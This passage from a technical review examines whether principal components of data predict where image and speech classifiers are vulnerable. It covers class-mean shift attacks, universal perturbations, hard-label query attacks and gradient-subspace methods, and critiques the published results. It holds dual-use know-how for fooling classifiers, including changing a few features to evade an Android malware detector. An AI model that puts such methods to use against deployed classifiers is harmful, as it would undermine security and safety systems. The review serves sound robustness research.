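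To sample from this set, they start with an image of uniform random noise, change it step by step along the gradient of the class's log-probability, keep every pixel between 0 and 1, and stop when the network is confident enough. They repeat this many times and compute the covariance matrix of the final images. They then take the top eigenvectors of this matrix and those of natural images, using as many as are needed to capture 90% of the variance in natural images. Finally, they average the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces.

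Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the alignment was at about chance level for standard networks and slightly above it for the most robust ones. As Salvatore and colleagues included more of a network's eigenvectors, the alignment grew almost linearly, close to the line for random subspaces. The images that a network classifies as trucks, for instance, therefore vary in mostly different ways from real photographs of trucks.

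This result is not good evidence against the top-component claim, because these eigenvectors are not perturbation directions. A perturbation is the difference between the final image and the starting one, whereas the covariance matrix describes the final images themselves, including the noise they started from. A tiny change is enough to make a standard network confident, so the final images are still almost pure noise. Uniform noise has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, in every direction. The eigenvalues that Salvatore and colleagues measured for standard networks peak sharply around 0.1, as we would expect if the images had changed little from that noise. When all the eigenvalues are nearly equal, the top eigenvectors are close to arbitrary, so they would align with natural images at about chance level whatever the network's sensitive directions were.

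Another problem appears with a linear classifier that accepts any input for which w·x exceeds a threshold. The sampling procedure moves noise images only along w, until they reach the threshold, so the final images vary less along w than along other directions. The classifier's only sensitive direction is therefore the lowest eigenvector of their covariance, and the top eigenvectors are directions to which the classifier doesn't respond. A test of the top-component claim with this method should probably look at the bottom of the network's spectrum, or use the covariance of the changes instead of the final images.

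The results for robust networks are more informative, because the images have to move much further from their starting points. Salvatore and colleagues measure how many dimensions a set of images fills with the participation ratio, (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ², which equals the number of dimensions when all eigenvalues are equal. The ratio was about 3,060 for a standard network's images, about 250 for those of the most robust networks, and about 10 for natural images of one class. The robust networks' images also had relatively more of their variation in smooth, large-scale patterns, like natural photographs, which may account for the slight increase in alignment with natural components. Robust training therefore seems to make the set of accepted images somewhat more like real ones, but these results don't identify the directions in which the networks remain vulnerable.

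*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) compares the components with a network's weights instead, and appears to find the reverse. In its networks, a linear function of the input switches each unit on or off, so every unit has an explicit weight vector in input space. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), the top components of the training data aligned more closely with the weights of normally trained networks than with those of adversarially trained ones.

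These results don't contradict each other, because units respond to the directions of their weight vectors, while the network may not respond to the top eigenvectors of accepted images. The weights are more direct evidence on the top-component claim, and they suggest that normal training follows the data covariance more than adversarial training does, at least on these simple datasets.

The explanation offered for this result is that PCA minimizes the distance from the data to a hyperplane, whereas adversarial training increases that distance. This seems backwards, because the hyperplane closest to the data is perpendicular to the lowest component, not the top one. If a unit's weight vector lies along the top component, the data are spread as widely as possible from its hyperplane.

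### Why distances along the top components predict accuracy

The nearest boundary rarely lies along the top components, but the distance to the boundary along those components is a good predictor of how well a network will classify new images. Mouton and colleagues call this distance the constrained margin. To measure it, they keep only the first three to eight components, depending on the dataset, and search for the nearest boundary point that an image can reach by moving along them.

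They tested the method on 550 trained networks from eight tasks. In each task, they ranked the networks by average margin on training images and compared that ranking with test accuracy. The average rank correlations mentioned earlier, 0.66 for constrained margins and 0.19 for ordinary ones, come from this test. For ordinary margins, a cruder first-order estimate gave 0.24, so measuring the distance to the nearest boundary more accurately did not improve the correlation.

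The results depended on which components were used. On CIFAR-10, blocks of ten components became less predictive further down the ranking and eventually gave negative correlations, so networks with larger margins along those components tended to be less accurate. Ten components chosen at random were also much less predictive than the first ten.

We can see why by comparing how an attack and natural variation affect the network's score. What an attacker with a given L2 budget can do depends on the length of the gradient, in which every component counts equally, whatever its variance. Natural images, however, differ much more along some components than others. Let gᵢ be the slope of the score along component i. To first order, if the slopes were the same at every image, the variance of the score across images would be

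Σᵢ gᵢ²λᵢ.

Here each squared slope is multiplied by the variance of the data along that component. An average top component of CIFAR-10 has roughly 100 times the variance of an average middle one, so the slope along a middle component must be about ten times as steep to have the same effect on the network's score for natural images. A network can therefore be most sensitive along middle components while its score on natural images depends mainly on the top ones.

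The same reasoning applies to distances. Suppose the boundary is 5 units away along a component with standard deviation 10, and 0.5 units away along one with standard deviation 0.05. The attacker will choose the second component because the boundary is closer. But a new photograph will often differ from a training image by more than 5 units along the first component, and almost never by 0.5 units along the second, which is ten standard deviations. The first distance therefore matters much more for accuracy on new images.

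The altered images fit this explanation. For the most accurate CIFAR-10 network, Mouton found that boundary points from the unrestricted search looked identical to the original images, while those from the constrained search had important parts darkened or their colours changed. On Fashion-MNIST, one pair of trousers gained the faint outline of a shoe, and the network classified it as an ankle boot. These changes are large, and something like them might occur among real images.

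A component can still have high variance without being very useful for accurate classification. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* reports that standard networks can fit at least 99% of the CIFAR-10 training set using only the first 16 components, but these components are not very useful for generalizing to new images. Although constrained margins can rank networks that see the whole image, the top components alone don't necessarily contain enough information to classify it.

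The method also did poorly on one of the two CINIC-10 tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.23 compared with 0.36 for ordinary margins. The networks in that task were trained without batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training. The networks in the other CINIC-10 task were trained with it, and the correlation there was 0.67. For the networks without it, a first-order version of the method worked best with 270 components, reaching 0.40. On the other three tasks used to develop the method, the best number was between two and five. Mouton could not explain the difference, but the principal components alone cannot account for it, because the two CINIC-10 tasks used the same dataset.

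## Can perturbations built from data alone fool a trained classifier?

Nearly all the perturbations in the previous section came from attacks that used the network's gradients. A more direct test is to build a perturbation without the network or a substitute for it, add it to ordinary inputs and count how many predictions change. This fooling rate has to be compared with that of a random perturbation of equal norm. It also matters whether the attacker used labels.

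### Shifting inputs towards another class

The best-documented attack of this kind doesn't use PCA at all. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, trained several models to tell threes from sevens in MNIST, then shifted the digits of each class towards the average digit of the other. If δ is half the difference between the two class means, the perturbation for an input with label y is

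r = −εy δ/‖δ‖.

The attacker needs labelled images and the label of the image under attack, but no model. The perturbation is the same for every image except for its sign.

For a linear classifier and two equally common classes, the average score on the correct side is w·δ. The shift lowers every such score by ε(w·δ)/‖δ‖, so the average reaches zero at ε = ‖δ‖, whatever the weights are. The attack is therefore small only if the class means are close together. These are the results for an L2 norm of 4:

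| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Cosine between final weights and class-mean difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 |

A norm of 4 is large for MNIST, where a typical digit has a norm of about 9. The shifted images are still easy to read, but some contain faint traces of the other digit. On the full ten-digit task, an attacker using the gradient of a fully connected network reached the network's decision boundary after an average distance of only 1.64.

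Tramèr and colleagues didn't test random perturbations of norm 4, but we can calculate their effect on the linear model. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.036 with the weights, so the class-mean shift moves the score about 15 times as far as random noise of the same size would. If we ignore the clipping of pixels to their permitted range, random noise is equally likely to raise or lower the score, so it can flip a correctly classified input at most half the time. Random noise of any size would therefore leave the model at least 49% accurate, whereas the shift reduced its accuracy to 39%.

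There is no such calculation for the networks, but Tramèr and colleagues compared distances to the boundary in several directions on MNIST. The boundary was closer in the direction of the nearest test image from another class, which anyone with labelled data can find, than in the direction of random images. It was closest in directions found by attacking the model.

A theorem also gives conditions under which the shift works on nonlinear models of the form f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where φ is everything before the final layer. Shifting the input moves φ(x) partly along the difference between the class means in feature space and partly perpendicular to it. If w is well enough aligned with that difference, and the perpendicular movement is small enough relative to the movement along it, the model misclassifies some of the shifted inputs. The theorem guarantees only that this share is above zero. The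 convolutional network didn't meet the condition on φ, and it was also the hardest to fool.

On all ten MNIST digits, perturbations with an L-infinity norm of 0.3 reduced accuracy to 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional network. The attack also worked on data that aren't images. The DREBIN dataset contains Android apps, some of them malware, each described in this experiment by 1,000 yes-or-no features. Changing an average of fewer than 10 features per app cut a linear model's accuracy from over 94% to 65%, and a neural network's to 72%.

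*Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2018) compared black-box attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Attacks that queried the target classifier were more successful than those that made no queries, including random perturbations and shifts along class-mean differences.

### Adding PCA to the class difference

Wang, Gu and Hou (2019) present a black-box attack that is "purely based on data samples" and uses PCA to derive vectors that describe how the classes differ. Comparing classes requires labels, so the attack uses inputs and labels but no model.

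If the attacker writes the class-mean difference in terms of all the principal components, the result is the same vector in different coordinates. PCA can change the attack only if the attacker drops some components or gives them new weights.

That choice can matter a lot. In the earlier linear example, the class means are ±(1, 0.1) and the variance is much larger along the first axis. Keeping only the top component of the class-mean difference would make the attack worse. Starting from a class mean, the attacker needs a step of 2.8 along that component, compared with 1.0 along the full difference. Dividing each coefficient by its component's variance reduces the step to 0.125, the smallest possible.

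However, dividing by the variances gives the least-squares weights C⁻¹c. An attacker who does this has trained a linear substitute model, even if the calculation looks like data analysis. The plain class-mean difference uses labels about as much as an attack can without becoming a substitute-model attack. To show that PCA improves on the class-mean difference, a study would have to compare perturbations from both methods at equal norm.

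### Two models with different weaknesses

Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a dataset on which two accurate models have different weaknesses. They started with a linear and a quadratic model that distinguish threes from sevens, both with over 98% accuracy. Perturbations of norm 4 computed from one model's gradients fooled the other more than 60% of the time.

They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image so that the pixels have opposite signs in threes and the same sign in sevens. The product of the two pixels therefore reveals the class, as in the logical operation XOR. A quadratic model can use this product, but a linear model can't, so the linear model still relies on the shape of the digit.

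Both models were still vulnerable, but to different perturbations. Ordinary gradient-based perturbations fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the centre pixels fooled the quadratic one. Presumably only one sign has to change, since reversing both leaves their product the same. Neither perturbation worked on the other model, and fooling both at once required combining the perturbations.

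PCA would not find the quadratic model's weakness. Suppose each centre pixel is ±a, with both signs equally common in each class. When the classes are pooled, the two pixels have equal variance and zero covariance, so PCA doesn't single out any combination of them. The class-mean difference is zero at both pixels, so the class-mean attack fails too. The artifact appears only in the covariance within each class, which is −a² for threes and a² for sevens.

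A more careful analysis of the labelled data could therefore reveal both weaknesses, but not which one a particular model has. The example is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves this way. But it shows that no general rule can predict a single weak direction from the data for every accurate model.

### Moving perpendicular to the data

The class-mean shift makes an input look slightly more like another class, as does the on-manifold part of an ordinary attack. In an example from Shamir and colleagues, that part darkened segments of an 8 to open its loops and turn it into a 2.

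Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Principal Component Adversarial Example*, propose moving inputs away from the data instead. Their idea of an adversarial region explains adversarial examples as perturbations perpendicular to the tangent plane of the data manifold. The tangent plane is the flat surface that best matches the manifold near a given input. Because the plane depends on the data and not on a classifier, this idea would explain why one perturbation can fool many models. It also suggests a way to make adversarial examples before any classifier exists, by using PCA to find the perpendicular directions.

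PCA can estimate a tangent plane from the data points nearest to the input. The top components span the plane, and the rest are perpendicular to it. Using only nearby points avoids some of the problems PCA has with curved data. On a circle of radius 1, for example, points within 0.1 radians of a given point have about 1,500 times as much variance along the circle as towards or away from its centre. Local PCA can therefore find the direction out of the circle, which PCA on the whole circle misses.

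Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic dataset, then on real ones. They report that their examples were competitive with those from model-based attacks at transferring between models, and more robust to defences. This is the most favourable result for PCA among these studies, because a tangent plane can be estimated without labels.

However, perpendicularity alone is unlikely to explain the result. With 100 neighbours in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, PCA finds variance in at most 99 directions, so a random vector is almost perpendicular to the plane. As with data in a flat subspace, making it exactly perpendicular would hardly strengthen an attack. If the perturbations transfer well, they must also point in particularly effective perpendicular directions or be large. Comparing them with random perpendicular vectors of the same norm would help to separate these explanations.

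Some independent evidence suggests that the perpendicular part of a perturbation does more damage. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that a model's loss on adversarial examples tended to fall as the part of the perturbation along the estimated tangent plane grew. It uses this finding to set a separate perturbation limit for each training example, with larger limits for more tangential perturbations. But these perturbations came from attacks on a model, so the finding doesn't show that the most damaging perpendicular direction can be found from the data alone.

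The number of principal components counted as tangent may also matter. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* suggests that the dimples in the dimpled manifold model might lie along the middle components. If so, an attacker who counted many of those components as tangent would leave some of the network's most sensitive directions out of the perturbation.

### Rebuilding speech from fewer components

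Alparslan, Alparslan and Burlick (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Networks in Audio Domain*, report a 100% success rate for a PCA attack that uses neither labels nor a model. They took 25 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech, split each into frequency components, applied PCA, and rebuilt the clip from only part of the result. DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network from Mozilla, transcribed none of the rebuilt clips perfectly.

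| Information retained | Average similarity | Average edit distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 87.9% | 9 |
| 80% | 73.9% | 14 |
| 65% | 42.2% | 22 |
| 35% | 37.5% | 33 |
| 10% | 27.5% | 46 |

The edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The similarity score counts exact matches between two sequences. Rebuilt audio samples would almost never match the originals exactly, so the score probably compares transcripts and doesn't measure how much the sound changed.

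The success rate is hard to interpret because any transcription error counts as a success. Alparslan and colleagues cite a word error rate of 6% for DeepSpeech. If word errors were independent, it would make at least one mistake in about 35% of unaltered seven-word sentences. The study reports no error rate for the original clips and no test with random noise of the same size.

The perturbation is also fairly large. If "95% retained" means 95% of the variance, the removed part has about 22% of the recording's L2 norm. In the same study, a gradient-based attack made DeepSpeech output the word "evil" by adding noise about 29 decibels quieter than the recording, or roughly 3.6% of its amplitude. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, could make the same network transcribe a recording as any phrase they chose, using audio over 99.9% similar to the original.

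At 10% retained, the attack simply degrades the speech, which Alparslan and colleagues say sounds very corrupted. Errors also increase steadily as they remove more of the signal, as we would expect from any loss of quality. The 95% version might be a real attack, but showing this would require the missing controls and a listening test with people.

A more promising version removes only the parts of a recording that listeners would hardly miss. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) splits recordings into frequencies, or into eigenvectors using singular spectrum analysis, a relative of PCA for time series. The weakest components of either kind contribute little to the audio, so if removing them changed the transcript, the network would be relying on parts of the signal that matter little to people.

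Even then, both methods decompose one recording at a time, so the result would say little about the principal components of training data.

### Noise with the statistics of an image

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses image statistics to choose an attack's starting direction. In a hard-label attack, the attacker can query the target but sees only the predicted label. The attacker usually picks a starting direction, finds how far the image must move along it before the label changes, and then uses more queries to improve the direction.

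Their starting direction requires no queries, labels or training data. They divide the image into small blocks and express each block as a sum of cosine patterns, from smooth to fine. They measure how much each pattern's strength varies from block to block, then draw random noise with the same variances, convert it to pixels, and keep only the sign of each pixel's change. The cosine patterns are close to the principal components of small patches of photographs, so the noise varies most in roughly the same directions as the patches, even though the method doesn't use PCA.

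On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, they measured how far images had to move before the label changed:

| Starting direction | Average L2 distance | Median L2 distance | Average L-infinity distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brighten every pixel | 114.9 | 121.2 | 0.354 |
| Gaussian noise | 49.4 | 46.7 | 0.363 |
| Fixed runs of alternating sign | 39.3 | 27.2 | 0.108 |
| Random coloured squares | 35.1 | 32.1 | 0.091 |
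| Noise with the image's variances | 28.9 | 26.1 | 0.078 |

The image-based noise fools the classifier at an average L2 distance 1.7 times shorter than Gaussian noise does. The L-infinity gap is much larger, but this is partly because Gaussian noise changes a few pixels a lot, while the image-based direction changes every pixel equally.

Most of the improvement doesn't require the image's variances. Random coloured squares achieve about 70% of the reduction in average L2 distance, and fixed runs of alternating sign achieve about 95% of the reduction in the median. In all of these starting directions, neighbouring pixels change together.

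Brightening every pixel is close to the top principal component of many photograph collections. Fooling the network this way required more than twice the L2 distance needed with Gaussian noise. This is evidence against the strict claim that the network is most vulnerable along the top component, though the network could still be sensitive to many other smooth patterns with high variance.

Liu and colleagues chose image variances because these seemed to track the network's sensitivity. They added noise to one cosine pattern at a time and measured the loss. For brightness patterns, the correlation between sensitivity and variance was 0.81 for a vision transformer and 0.70 for an adversarially trained network, but only 0.03 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's correlations for the two colour channels were above 0.9, but all three networks were much less sensitive to colour than to brightness.

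### The proof of positive alignment

Liu and colleagues also prove that their starting direction has positive expected alignment with the sign of the true gradient. The proof replaces the gradient with a random Gaussian surrogate, whose variance in each frequency band comes from the measured sensitivities. It then relies on two main assumptions:

- The noise and the surrogate are positively correlated, on average across the frequency bands.
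- The signs of the surrogate match those of the true gradient closely enough that the error from using the surrogate is smaller than the alignment gained.

The rest follows from the arcsine law, a standard result. If two zero-mean, jointly Gaussian variables have correlation ρ, the expected product of their signs is (2/π) arcsin ρ, which is positive whenever ρ is positive.

The problem is the assumption that the noise and the gradient are correlated, because similar variances don't imply correlation. The attacker draws the noise without using the model, and any draw is as likely as its opposite. For a fixed gradient, the expected alignment is therefore zero, apart from a negligible effect of how the method treats pixels with no change. Liu and colleagues use the same symmetry to prove that ordinary random noise has zero expected alignment.

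Matching the variances can still help, because it makes large alignments more common in both directions. Suppose the noise has the data covariance C, and G is the gradient covariance. Compared with equally strong white noise, the average squared effect on the model's output is, to first order, larger by a factor of

D · tr(CG) / (tr C · tr G),

where D is the number of input dimensions and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The noise has an advantage if this factor is above 1. For CIFAR-10, the factor would be about 28 if the gradients were spread evenly over the first 98 components, and about 0.1 if they were spread evenly over the rest. The top components don't have to match the gradients individually for this kind of noise to work.

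But the noise is equally likely to have either sign, so about half the draws initially push the score the wrong way. The class-mean attack uses labels to choose the sign, while a hard-label attacker can find it by querying the classifier.

The starting direction mainly reduces the number of queries the attack needs. With an L-infinity limit of 0.05, the full attack fooled ResNet-50 on 20.5% of images within 5 queries and 51.5% within 50. ADBA, an earlier attack that starts by brightening every pixel, fooled it on no images within 5 queries and 22.5% within 50. Both attacks fooled it on 100% of images within 5,000 queries.

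The benefit also depends on the search that follows. Liu and colleagues tested both starting directions on an adversarially trained network with a limit of 500 queries. With ADBA's search, brightening every pixel succeeded on 45.0% of images, compared with 28.5% for the image-based noise. With their own search, which keeps neighbouring pixels of the same sign together, the image-based noise did slightly better, succeeding on 47.0% of images compared with 45.0% for brightening every pixel.

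The same paper also tests noise based on the model's measured sensitivity instead of the image's variances. Concentrating the noise on ResNet-50's most sensitive frequency raised success on that network by 8.5 percentage points with 50 queries, but using a frequency chosen for the wrong model cut success on a vision transformer by 21%. The image statistics were the same for both networks, so they could not have been used to choose the right frequency for each.

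## What do analyses that use gradients find that data analysis misses?

The most effective spectral attacks also use PCA, or something close to it, but they apply it to gradients, perturbations or weights instead of inputs. Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020), in *Universalization of any adversarial attack using very few test examples*, give the simplest version:

1. For each of n inputs, compute an attack direction, such as the gradient of the model's loss, and scale it to length 1.
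2. Stack the directions as the rows of a matrix M.
3. Find the top right singular vector of M, which is the unit vector v that makes ‖Mv‖ largest.
4. Scale v to the allowed norm and add it to every input.

The vector v is the top eigenvector of MᵀM/n, the gradient covariance G calculated from unit-length gradients. If the rows of M were the mean-centered training inputs instead, the same steps would return the first principal component of the data.

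### Universal perturbations from a few images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a decomposition like this to find their 100-dimensional subspace for CaffeNet, but they computed their universal perturbation, v, with a different procedure. It starts with v = 0 and goes through the images one at a time. Whenever v doesn't fool the network on an image, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra step that does, adds it to v, and shrinks v if it has become too long.

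Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, look inside the network instead. The Jacobian J(x) of a hidden layer is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to the input, so a small perturbation v changes those outputs by about J(x)v. They look for the v of fixed size that changes them most across a sample of images, by maximizing

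Σₓ ‖J(x)v‖_q^q subject to ‖v‖_p = 1.

With p = q = 2, the solution is the top eigenvector of Σₓ J(x)ᵀJ(x). The four-step algorithm would find the same vector if it had one row for every hidden unit at every image and kept the rows at their original lengths. The problem is harder for other values of p and q, and *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) reports solving it with the power method, an iterative technique. The method uses no labels, and with 64 images it produced a perturbation that fooled a network on more than 60% of 50,000 images.

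Kamath and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet networks, again with 64 images. The L2 norms are percentages of the average image's norm. The figures in the last column come from Khrulkov and Oseledets, who limited the L-infinity norm to 10.

| Network | Top singular vector of gradients, norm 4% | Same, norm 14.2% | Iterative algorithm, norm 4% | Same, norm 14.2% | Jacobian singular vector |
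| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 12% | 34% | 11% | 36% | 52% |
| VGG19 | 13% | 38% | 11% | 31% | 60% |
| ResNet50 | 10% | 28% | 9% | 28% | 44% |

The gradient method matches the iterative algorithm here only because both had just 64 images. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the iterative algorithm fools at least half of images when it has about 2,000 to learn from, and its fooling rate at a norm of 4% can reach about 80%. The gradient method did no better with 1,024 images than with 64.

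There is also no random baseline. At a norm of 4%, random directions fooled CaffeNet on 10% of images, about the same rate as the top singular vector on these newer networks. Larger random perturbations would fool more, so we can't tell how far the 14.2% results exceed chance.

The Jacobian method is clearly stronger than the gradient method. A perturbation with an L-infinity limit of 10 can have an L2 norm of up to about 3,900, or 7.8% of the average image's norm. At a similar relative norm of 7.1%, the gradient method had fooling rates of only 16% to 21%. Part of the Jacobian method's advantage probably comes from tuning, since Khrulkov and Oseledets searched for the best layer and values of p and q.

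### Why the top gradient eigenvectors work

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, explain when an attacker can succeed while moving only within a small subspace. Let η(x) be the input gradient scaled to length 1, and let the columns of V be the top k eigenvectors of the gradient covariance of η. On average, the share of η's squared length inside the subspace is s, the sum of the top k eigenvalues. The share outside averages 1 − s and is never negative, so by Markov's inequality

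P(‖Vᵀη(x)‖ < α) ≤ (1 − s)/(1 − α²).

Suppose the top 100 eigenvectors hold 90% of the gradients' squared length. With α = 0.5, at most 13% of inputs then have less than half of their gradient's length in the subspace those eigenvectors span. A random subspace would need about a quarter of all dimensions, or about 37,600 for a standard ImageNet input, to contain half of a typical gradient's length.

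To get from gradients to wrong labels, Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the gradient doesn't change too abruptly between an input and the boundary. For a two-class model, the fooling rate within the subspace is then at least roughly

P(f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ α′ε) − δ − γ.

Here ε is the L2 budget, δ is the share of inputs with poorly aligned gradients (at most 13% in the example), and γ is the share with very weak gradients. The constant α′ is at most 1 and depends on the alignment and the smoothness of the model.

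The same argument works for the principal components of the data if we replace s with tr(VᵀGV), where the columns of V are now the first k principal components and G is the covariance of the unit gradients. No k-dimensional subspace can contain a larger average share of the gradients than the span of the top k eigenvectors of G, so the principal components can at best match that share. We need gradients to calculate the difference between the two shares, which measures what PCA on the inputs misses.

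Dohmatob and colleagues also prove a result that requires no gradients. If the inputs assigned to one class fill a bounded region uniformly, a small step in a random direction fools the classifier on nearly all of them. The step's length is about 1/√d of a typical input's norm, where d is the number of dimensions. For ImageNet, that would be around 0.3%. Real photographs don't seem to behave this way, since even much larger random perturbations rarely fooled CaffeNet.

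### A shared direction may need two signs

Kamath and colleagues state a theorem that if the top eigenvalue is close to 1, adding the same multiple of the top eigenvector to every input fools the model almost as often as the original attack. But an eigenvector has no preferred sign, and their proof shows only that one of the two signs works for each input. The sign that works could differ between inputs, so with a fixed sign the argument guarantees only half the stated rate.

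In a linear classifier with two equally common classes, every attack direction lies along the weight vector w, so the top eigenvalue is exactly 1. But adding a multiple of w to all inputs moves one class towards the boundary and the other away from it, so at most half the inputs change label.

Choi and Farnia (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Directions*, avoid this problem by fixing only the direction u and letting the attacker choose a signed step τ for each input. If g is the gradient of the loss at an input and the attacker pays a penalty of λτ²/2, the net gain is approximately

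τ(u·g) − λτ²/2.

The best step is τ = (u·g)/λ, which gives a gain of (u·g)²/2λ. The average gain over the inputs is largest when u is the top principal component of the loss gradients (without subtracting their mean). If the attacker has to add the same perturbation to every input, the first-order gain is proportional to u·ḡ, where ḡ is the average gradient, so the best direction is ḡ. For the linear classifier above, the gradients of the two classes roughly cancel, so ḡ is close to zero even though the top component is exactly w.

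Choi and Farnia argue that a fixed perturbation is also easier to defend against, because a defender who knows it in advance can subtract it from every input. This doesn't work when the attacker varies the step. They report that their directions transfer better between architectures than universal perturbations from standard gradient methods do.

They also describe the earlier analysis by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues as a decomposition of the data matrix. But the matrix contained perturbations, so the analysis is not evidence for PCA on inputs.

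### Networks are attacked along the directions they use

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) asked whether sensitive directions are also useful for classification. For each class, they moved images to the decision boundary and found the directions in which the boundary curves most on average. Adding a faint diamond-stripe pattern from one of these directions made a CIFAR-10 network classify almost any image as a frog. Moving images in directions where the boundary was flat had little effect on the class scores.

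They then projected images onto subspaces made from these directions and measured accuracy. With relatively few strongly curved directions, the network could often classify images nearly as well as usual. The same subspaces contained most of the length of perturbations from several standard attacks.

Jetley and colleagues found the same pattern without the curvature calculation, by stacking DeepFool perturbations and ordering their singular vectors by singular value. Classifiers kept much more of their accuracy on images projected onto the leading vectors than on images projected onto the same number of trailing ones.

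This is good evidence that the network is vulnerable along the directions it learned to use. It also fits the claim that vulnerability depends on the data together with its labels, since training can make a direction useful only if it helps to separate the labels. PCA on the inputs doesn't use the labels, so it can't distinguish the directions that separate them from those that don't.

As they enlarged a subspace, the images' projections onto it grew longer and the perturbations needed within it grew shorter. This is weak evidence for the top-component claim because both changes are largely automatic. A larger subspace contains at least as much of every image and gives an attacker at least as many options. A fairer test would compare subspaces of the same size that contain different amounts of image variance.

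Jetley and colleagues also show that much of the vulnerability is specific to each image, so even the best shared direction is a poor substitute for an image's own gradient. On AlexNet, a network very similar to CaffeNet, DeepFool perturbations made separately for each image had an average L2 norm of 64. The universal perturbation for CaffeNet had a norm of 2,000, apparently on the same pixel scale, and still failed on 15% of images.

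### Using another model's gradients

An attacker without access to the target can take gradients from other models. QEBA, a hard-label attack by Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, does this to save queries. It estimates the target's gradient by adding small random perturbations to an image on the decision boundary and recording which ones change the label. If the perturbations come from an n-dimensional subspace that contains a fraction ρ of the gradient's length, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient after B queries is about

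cρ√(B/n),

where c is between 0.64 and 1. With 100 queries in all 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet input, it is only about 0.02. Li and colleagues report reaching ρ = 0.5 with a sixteenth of the dimensions. A random subspace of that size would have ρ = 0.25 and give no improvement, so theirs doubles the cosine.

They tested three such subspaces. One consists of the top 9,408 principal components of gradients averaged over five substitute models, calculated from 280,000 images. The other two contain smooth patterns and need neither training data nor gradients. This is the share of attacks on an ImageNet network that reached a given mean squared error from the target image:

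| Subspace | Error 0.001 within 5,000 queries | Error 0.0001 within 10,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16% | 6% |
| Components of substitute gradients | 36% | 20% |
| Enlarged low-resolution patterns | 40% | 32% |
| Low-frequency patterns | 42% | 30% |

There were only 50 image pairs, so the differences among the three subspaces in the middle column amount to at most three attacks. Still, using the gradients of five networks gave no advantage over choosing smooth patterns. Li and colleagues suggest that 280,000 images may be too few for PCA in so many dimensions. They expect the method to transfer because, they say, the components are fairly stable across models, but they don't measure the angles between different models' components.

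Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, provide a better test of what models share. They take gradients from a reference network, emphasize the pixels that matter most to its decisions, and train an autoencoder to compress the result. An existing query attack then draws its random perturbations from the autoencoder's output. Their target was a ResNet-50 that had learned to identify bird species from scratch, and they varied the images used to compute the reference gradients:

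| Images used for the gradients | Median L2 norm of successful attack |
| --- | --- |
| None (attack without a subspace) | 1.81 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.79 |
| Faces | 0.75 |
| Caltech-101, varied objects | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, varied objects | 0.58 |

Gradients computed on photographs of faces, using a network never trained on the bird dataset, cut the required perturbation by more than half. Much of the useful subspace therefore can't depend on the target's particular images or labels. It may come from properties that photographs share, or from similar architectures. Liu and colleagues also found that including more bird pictures in the ImageNet sample made the attack stronger, so the content of the images still matters somewhat.

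If a useful subspace is so general, someone might find it by analyzing almost any collection of photographs, or by choosing smooth patterns without any data. But the attack still needs many queries to find the right direction within the subspace, and that direction depends on the target.

Liu and colleagues also tried ordinary PCA on the gradients and found it about as effective as using no subspace, which seems to contradict QEBA. This may be because they extracted 9,024 components from the gradients of 9,000 images. If each image supplied one gradient, the gradients spanned at most 9,000 directions, so PCA kept all of them instead of selecting those with the most variance.

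Their theoretical argument also doesn't show that different inputs share a low-dimensional subspace. They show that, to first order, the smallest perturbation at an input is a combination of the gradients of the class scores there, so it lies in a subspace with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. But this subspace can differ from input to input.

### Finding weak directions in the weights

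*Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models* (Yan and Tian, 2025) presents IntriUAP, an attack that uses the target model's weights but no images. Each linear layer amplifies some input directions more than others, and it amplifies the top right-singular vector of its weight matrix the most. IntriUAP passes a perturbation through the linear layers and adjusts it so that the input to each layer aligns as closely as possible with that layer's top right-singular vector. It uses gradients of this alignment score rather than of a classification loss.

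With an L-infinity limit of 10, the fooling rates on ImageNet were:

| Network | IntriUAP, no images | Iterative algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | IntriUAP with first half of the layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 94.0% | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| VGG16 | 93.4% | 78.3% | 67.1% |
| VGG19 | 92.3% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 60.4% | 79.9% | 56.2% |

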